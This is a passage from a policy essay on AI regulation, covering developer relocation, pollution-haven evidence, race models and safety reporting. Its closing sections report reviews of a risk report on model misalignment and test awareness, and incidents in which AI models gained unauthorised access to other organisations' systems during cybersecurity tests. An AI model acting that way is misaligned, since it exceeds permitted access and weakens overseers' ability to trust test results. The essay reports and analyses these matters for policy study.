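If one county refuses a permit for a data center, the developer can build in the next county and lose only what it spent on the first application. Moving doesn't avoid rules about selling in a market, such as the EU's AI Act. A laboratory that trains its models in Texas instead of Frankfurt must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. New York's law likewise covers models that a large developer deploys in the state, wherever it trained them, and California's SB 53 identifies developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of where they are headquartered.

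Whether a company would leave a market to avoid compliance costs depends on the company's size. Suppose the three firms used earlier to compare compliance costs each earn a fifth of their revenue in Europe. By leaving, the leading laboratory would lose $13 billion a year and save about $20 million in European compliance costs. The newcomer would lose $120 million and save $5 million. The startup earns $4 million in Europe and would spend $5 million to comply, so it would leave.

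Market size also affects whether companies move. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so companies would have less reason to stay and comply with a strict British rule than with an EU one.

### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have looked for relocation longest in manufacturing, where strict environmental rules may push dirty production to places with lax ones. They call this the pollution haven effect. Early studies often found no effect, or found that the United States imported more of the goods with low pollution-control costs. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) gives two reasons. Mexico's advantage was in labor-intensive industries that happened to be fairly clean, so comparisons across industries made strict American rules appear not to push production abroad.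 The usual measure of strictness, the share of an industry's value added that it spends on controlling pollution, is also misleading, because when imports replace an industry's dirtiest plants, the average cost for the remaining plants falls, making the rules look less strict.

Levinson and Taylor instead followed about 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986, when that share roughly doubled. To correct for the misleading average, they predicted each industry's pollution costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. They estimated that a 1% rise in these costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, that came to $14 million more a year from Mexico and $79 million more from Canada, or about 10% of the growth in trade. Their method failed one standard statistical test, so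 the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the effects stayed positive in every variation they tried.

Imports are an indirect sign of relocation. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that studies of imports do not measure how American policy changes production abroad. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews research on where companies put their plants, and the results depend heavily on how far a plant would have to move.

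| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Counties within New York State, 1980–1990 | Strictly regulated counties drew nearly 63% fewer relocating plants |
| American states, 1982 | No systematic effect on where new plants opened |
| American multinationals, 1980s and 1990s | Companies in strictly regulated counties increased foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9% |
| British companies | High compliance costs did not make a company more likely to set up a foreign subsidiary |

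Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that effects look stronger over short distances because neighboring counties differ less in other ways. A company keeps its workers and customers when it moves to the next county but may lose them if it moves overseas.

The 63% figure also exaggerates the loss, because companies that avoid one county usually build in the comparison county instead. Suppose 100 plants would have split evenly between two counties, but a strict rule in one leaves it with 27 and the other with 73. The strict county has 63% fewer plants than its neighbor, but it has lost only 23 of its 50, or 46%, and the state has lost none.

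The industries with the highest pollution costs are the hardest to move, as Ederington, Levinson and Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*. They found that these costs had a significant effect on imports in polluting industries that could move easily, and on imports from developing countries. Training an AI model is easier to move than making steel because the finished model can be sent by cable, but compliance costs give AI developers less reason to move. American steel, paper and oil-refining companies spent about 1% of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005, and manufacturers in general spent 0.4%. The earlier estimates for the AI laws were 0.08% of spending for a leading laboratory and 0.33% for a newcomer.

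In one study in the review, factories in strictly regulated counties grew more slowly during the 1980s than factories elsewhere, but they were less likely to close. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that tough requirements for new plants may have given existing ones some monopoly power.

### Crops that Europe would not grow

Genetically modified crops are a closer parallel to AI, because the obstacle was an approval requirement and it affected a whole field of research. The EU approved no new modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay". American regulators meanwhile approved new varieties steadily, and American farmers now plant modified seed on more than 90% of their corn, soybean and cotton land. European farmers grow one modified crop commercially,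 an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain.

Some of the research also left Europe. The German chemical company BASF applied in 1996 to sell a potato modified to produce industrial starch, and the EU approved it in 2010. Two years later BASF stopped selling it in Europe and announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business from Germany to North Carolina. Monsanto, then the largest American seed company, said in 2013 that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new crops in the EU.

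Regulation was only part of the reason. BASF said that consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology. European supermarkets had begun removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products around the time the approvals stopped. BASF would have had few buyers even if regulators had acted quickly.

Modified crops also show that a large market's preferences can affect producers in other countries. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat that it had developed for North America, partly because American and Canadian farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The EU's rule on growing modified crops, by contrast, moved farming abroad. The EU allowed imports of many modified crops that its own farmers could not or did not grow, and European livestock eat large amounts of modified soybeans from North and South America.

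### Data centers that go elsewhere

Data-center permits are the AI rules most like a county's pollution limits, since a developer can avoid them by choosing another site. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, claims in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026) that when a town refuses a data center, the money "doesn't disappear, it relocates". The post's main example is Apex, North Carolina, where a developer proposed a 250-megawatt campus beside a nuclear plant. Water and power were plentiful, so the town's one-year moratorium is the obvious reason the developer withdrew. But the post doesn't show that the developer moved to another site.

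Other refusals led to short moves or none. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large proposed data center and supply it with water. The developer kept the site and changed to a cooling system that needed much less water. SpaceX's campus near Brownsville, Texas, avoided a local moratorium without moving. These cases fit the pollution studies, which found the strongest effects between neighboring counties.

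Moves between states are harder to identify, because developers often pursue several sites at once and build on whichever gets power first. If a company loses a vote in Indiana and then builds in Ohio, it may have been planning the Ohio site all along. Better evidence of a move would be a new site that the company added after the refusal, for the same customer and at about the same size. A developer that has waited years for a grid connection also has a strong reason to stay and negotiate, since it would lose its place in the queue by leaving.

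Some American companies are building data centers abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus that could reach five gigawatts. That November Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain. OpenAI also chose a site in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap.

Local refusals in the United States probably did not cause these projects. Moratoriums were still rare there when the partners announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The Gulf states had energy, land and government investment funds, and they wanted AI services of their own. Building there also added an approval step, because exporting Nvidia's best chips to the region requires a license from the US Commerce Department. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the department authorized G42, the Emirati company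 building the Abu Dhabi campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of those chips.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that most growth in 2027 will still be in the United States, but developers chose most of the US sites before the moratoriums spread. Any move abroad in response to the moratoriums would therefore show up in 2028 at the earliest. A long permit freeze in Texas could cause such a move, particularly if other states with spare power also froze permits.

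### Products that reach Europe late

No leading laboratory has abandoned the European market, which is too large to give up. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Companies have instead withheld particular products from Europe, usually for a few months.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Source of the difficulty |
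|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | Data protection law |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection law |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
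| Meta's open-weight models that process images | License terms from 2024 barred companies based in the EU from using them | Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment |

Regulation did cause these delays, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Apple objected to a substantive rule that required it to make its products work with competitors' products. The closest case to missing paperwork was Bard, which Google postponed after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. The delays did not prevent the companies from training their models or selling them elsewhere.

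A company can have good reason to hold back a product from Europe without leaving the market, because the AI Act's maximum fine is based on worldwide revenue while the product would earn only European sales. For a laboratory with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion. Suppose a new feature would earn $50 million in Europe during the months before regulators clarify a disputed requirement. The company does better to wait if the chance of the maximum fine is above roughly one in 39.

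A company can use its license to withhold even an open-weight model, as Meta did in Europe. A European startup could easily have found the files, but it had no legal right to build a product on them. This hurt European companies that adapt other developers' models, while Meta lost little revenue because it distributed the models free.

The EU's code of practice was a more direct test of how laboratories respond to the AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the law. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French laboratory Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went beyond the act and would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. Meta still has to obey the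 act and must show its compliance in another way.

### How close China is

The technical lead could pass to China without any American company moving. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind.

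Some newer evidence suggests a smaller gap. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. But GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it, was still behind the American frontier in CAISI's July evaluation (CAISI, 2026).

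A shrinking gap between American and Chinese AI would not show that American paperwork was responsible, since no American AI law delays training or release. Chinese laboratories can catch up by training on American models' answers, and they may also be improving their own methods. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the constraints on Chinese laboratories to limited capital and American export controls on chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The government rule with the clearest effect on this race is therefore the American license requirement for chip exports, which slows Chinese laboratories.

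### Why American companies use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that build products with Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

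This is a movement of customers, which the report attributes to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier. It adds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes at the same price. These causes concern prices and business strategy, and AI law is not among them. Complying with AI law also costs a leading laboratory too little to explain a large difference in price. According to the committees, Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing power.

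Regulation could still have contributed if fear of future rules discouraged American companies from releasing open-weight models. But the state laws don't forbid such releases, and a company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason not to give it away.

The committees worry that companies will find the Chinese models hard to replace. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American company that switched to Chinese models to save money could then lose access to later versions, though it would keep the files it had already downloaded.

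The report's 12 recommendations include a list of the AI components in each product, a standard for where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The first two would add procedure. All three would apply to products and contracts in the United States, so a developer could not avoid them by training models elsewhere.

### Weakening rules to win the race

Fear of relocation can change the law even if nobody relocates. In testimony for the R Street Institute, Thierer told Congress that America "must race ahead" to win the competition with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy that often follows from such arguments the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that governments give up safety oversight in the hope of gaining security through AI dominance. He argues that this defeats its own purpose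 because each country drops its safeguards for fear that the others will, which leaves all of them more exposed.

Abiri says the policy makes sense only if rules slow development substantially, the speed gained produces a lasting lead, and that lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards.

Abiri disputes that the lead is lasting, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He sees little sense in giving up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. Epoch AI's figures show that any particular American model loses its advantage quickly, but American companies have replaced it each time, so the country has stayed ahead since 2023. A supporter of racing could reply that a seven-month lead is worth defending if it can be renewed indefinitely. However, the same figures show that the lead survived the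 first years of European regulation and, so far, the first state law.

Abiri claims more than the evidence supports when he writes that well-designed rules often speed up innovation and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers. This is a version of the Porter hypothesis, economist Michael Porter's idea that strict rules can push companies into improvements that more than repay the cost. The review Abiri cites in support, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, finds that environmental rules encourage cleaner technology, but concludes that the benefits do not seem large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated companies. The review does support a more modest version of his argument, because it finds that these costs are usually small compared with everything else that affects competition. A government that scraps its rules should therefore not expect to gain much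 speed. For AI, this applies to disclosure and reporting duties, but it would not apply to a long approval process before each training run.

The value of a lead depends on what it protects against. Abiri expects deregulation to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build later. In the long term, he fears that competing countries will deploy AI systems they cannot control. Rivals can also obtain the dangerous capabilities that a country rushes to build. The House committees, from the opposite political side, describe something similar. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anyone could download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards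 for a few thousand dollars.

Thierer's side can use the same case. Out of caution, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but a comparable ability was in circulation within six months. An American rule requiring that caution would have had the same limit, unless China had adopted one too or the Chinese laboratory had depended on American models to catch up. Abiri's argument is strongest against repealing safeguards to gain a few months. It is weaker as a defense of safeguards that only one country adopts, because dangerous models can cross borders as easily as useful ones.

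## Whether slower or more concentrated development is safer

Much of the concern about the speed and concentration of AI development comes from people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. For them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it makes the eventual systems safer, and having three laboratories instead of six could make development either safer or more dangerous.

### Why more competitors can mean less care

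*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

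In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if that team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that is above 1.

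Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them. With ten competitors, a team will probably lose anyway, so its own carelessness seldom matters, but cutting corners still improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer competitors. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
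|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

If compliance costs drove two of five teams out, the risk in the first column would fall from 60% to 33%. This is the best theoretical case for entrenchment, but it depends on every team having the same chance of winning. Compliance costs would mostly drive out the weakest teams, which would do little to reduce the competitive pressure on the leaders.

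More teams can even lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The table's columns also bear on disclosure laws. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, but laboratories already test their models and publish scores. Going from private to public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk in the table, but raises it for two teams from 33% to 42% when µ = 2 and e = 1. The state AI laws mostly require companies to publish their precautions, which the model leaves out. A company might be more willing to be careful if it knows that a rival is being careful.

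An enforced minimum would work better than removing competitors. If a regulator required all five teams to choose s = 0.9, each would still win one time in five, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 10%. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.24 to 0.54. No team would choose this level alone, because it would be less likely to win. Such a minimum is a substantive rule, and a duty only to report s would leave the teams racing as before.

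### What a few companies could do with the lead

The model includes only the teams' payoffs, so it leaves out what everyone else loses if one company wins. Vipra and Korinek accept that competition may push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that a dominant producer may give more weight to the harm its systems could cause. But they expect a concentrated industry to charge more, supply less and widen inequality.

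Vipra and Korinek also warn about much of the economy running on one model. If every hospital in a country used the same model, a serious flaw in it would disrupt them all at once, whereas if five suppliers each served a fifth of the hospitals, a flaw in one model would disrupt 20% of them and patients could go elsewhere. They also expect a concentrated industry to capture its regulators more easily, which would weaken the main outside check on such flaws.

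Concentration probably weakens other outside checks too. Rival laboratories employ many of the people best able to judge a company's safety claims, and offer jobs to employees who quit in protest. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists outside the companies already know far less than those inside. Outsiders also have better incentives in one respect, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from going faster.

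Having fewer competitors would help most against an accident in a rushed project. It would not help if a company or government used a working system to dominate everyone else. Proposals to restrain AI through international agreements raise the same problem. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports slowing AI when safety requires it, but one of his main worries is that many international schemes would concentrate power over AI or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. A single company that slows down on its own creates less of this problem.

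### Agreeing to slow down

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make binding agreements, and each gains by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others. Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less bleak. In his example, two countries are developing superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and builds it first, 60% if the second does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects the second to rush, it should rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. But if it expects the second to hold back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which is probably more than winning is worth.

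Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. Carlsmith adds that real leaders may have false beliefs, and one who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the others do.

A small industry should find it easier to agree to slow down, because fewer pairs of laboratories have to trust each other. Three laboratories form three pairs, while ten form 45. But a small number of companies can also more easily fix prices or hold back products, so an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel.

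On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

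American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it allows them to reach the same decision separately. The subscribers would therefore have to show an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Anthropic's later six-week delay, which its rivals did not match, looks like a decision it made alone.

The suit could still discourage cooperation. In a stag hunt, a player makes cooperation more likely by announcing that it will hold back if the others do, but a company's lawyers may now advise against such an announcement. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

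### What extra time is worth

Like Lowenstein, Carlsmith wants delay because safety research takes time, which he thinks will be true even if AI systems do most of the work. He distinguishes two ways for one company to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", spending the months it is ahead on safety, or drop out of the race and fall behind. Burning a lead gives the company only as much time as its lead, and if it drops out, the remaining companies still pose the original risk. But it could then put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

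One objection in Grace's list is that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If so, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Suppose work on an old model is a quarter as useful as work on its successor. A 60-day delay before training would then be worth 15 days of research on the new model, while the same delay after training would be worth the full 60 if the rule let safety researchers use the model in the meantime.

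Grace also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's concern that campaigns against AI progress mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones reach advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint, and it partly applies to SB 53, which holds each large developer to its own promises. A uniform minimum would slow the reckless company at least as much as the careful one, but it could not bind laboratories in countries without the rule.

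Grace suspects that people often dismiss limited obstacles, assuming that a temporary delay is worth nothing or that a rule that misses some projects is useless. Carlsmith likewise thinks that even temporary restraint could help a great deal, and he puts particular weight on being able to slow down later if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Forecasters expect the waiting periods now under discussion to postpone superintelligence by a few months at most. Much of the value of these periods may therefore come from building the ability to slow down later.

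Delay can also do harm. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could provoke political backlash, and that an overhang of unused advances could overwhelm a society that has not adapted. He would also keep funding technical safety research, since extra time helps little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Dickens worried that weak rules might reduce the political demand for strong ones. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can also lower safety directly, by changing which company pays for safety.

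In their model, a generalist develops a general-purpose AI system and brings it to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The finished product earns rβ₁, of which the generalist gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest. Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of a little more would equal its share of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at β₀ = δr/(2c₀), and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁).

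If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a regulator requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.49 and applies the rule only to the specialist.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety the generalist adds | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 |
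| Safety of the finished product | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The generalist stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist does so because a tiny profit is better than none. A minimum of 0.38 would lower safety further, to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist does better by investing as it did before. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety if both companies stay in the market.

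In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies can renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. The generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule lowers safety for any split in which both companies get a share.

The result holds only if the rule applies to the specialist alone and sets a minimum slightly below the level the companies would have reached without it. The generalist must also have been paying for some safety voluntarily, and the specialist must be able to fix whatever the generalist neglects. If the specialist couldn't, it would have no product to sell, and the generalist would have to do the work or lose its revenue.

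Minimums for both companies can work much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company was willing to do more if the other did too, and the rule requires both to. This may be one reason why some companies ask for regulation.

The state frontier laws apply to developers of general models, and Europe's act has duties for both those developers and the companies that build products on their models, so neither has the structure that backfires. A policy like the one Ng prefers, with rules mainly on AI's uses, comes closer. If Congress overrode the state frontier laws and left only modest rules for products such as hiring software, developers of general models would have a reason to leave safety to their customers. The theory applies only loosely to today's laws, though, because most of their duties require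 documents rather than a minimum level of safety.

### Whether paperwork changes what companies do

Published safety documents could still affect risk by revealing problems or by making companies look for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is a useful test because outsiders reviewed it. Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Among other claims, it said that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It also acknowledged that the models might recognize tests more often than it believed, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

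Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

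The report therefore supported a conclusion about the models of July 2026, but the reason for that conclusion will stop applying as models improve. The report did not show that Anthropic could make a more capable model safe, and people who read only the public version would have overestimated the company's monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk from AI that automates research had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

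Carlsmith wants laboratories to submit safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that the company met clear standards. METR's review suggests that the outcome would depend heavily on the standard. A certifier who asked only whether current risk was low would probably have approved Anthropic's models, while one who required confident evidence against misalignment would have refused.

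The certifier's independence would matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The October review showed that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but it could not make Anthropic act on them. Illinois's compulsory audits will not depend on a company's goodwill in the same way, but the company will still choose its auditor, and the law's ban on financial interests would not cover the social ties that concern Gyges.

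A document that proves little about safety can still disclose useful facts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights several admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had let unmonitored agents operate with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the clearest sign that outside review can change a company's conduct. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

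Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It had found the missing set while preparing the files, before METR could have reviewed them. California's law does not require companies to share transcripts, so complying with it alone might not have uncovered the fourth incident.
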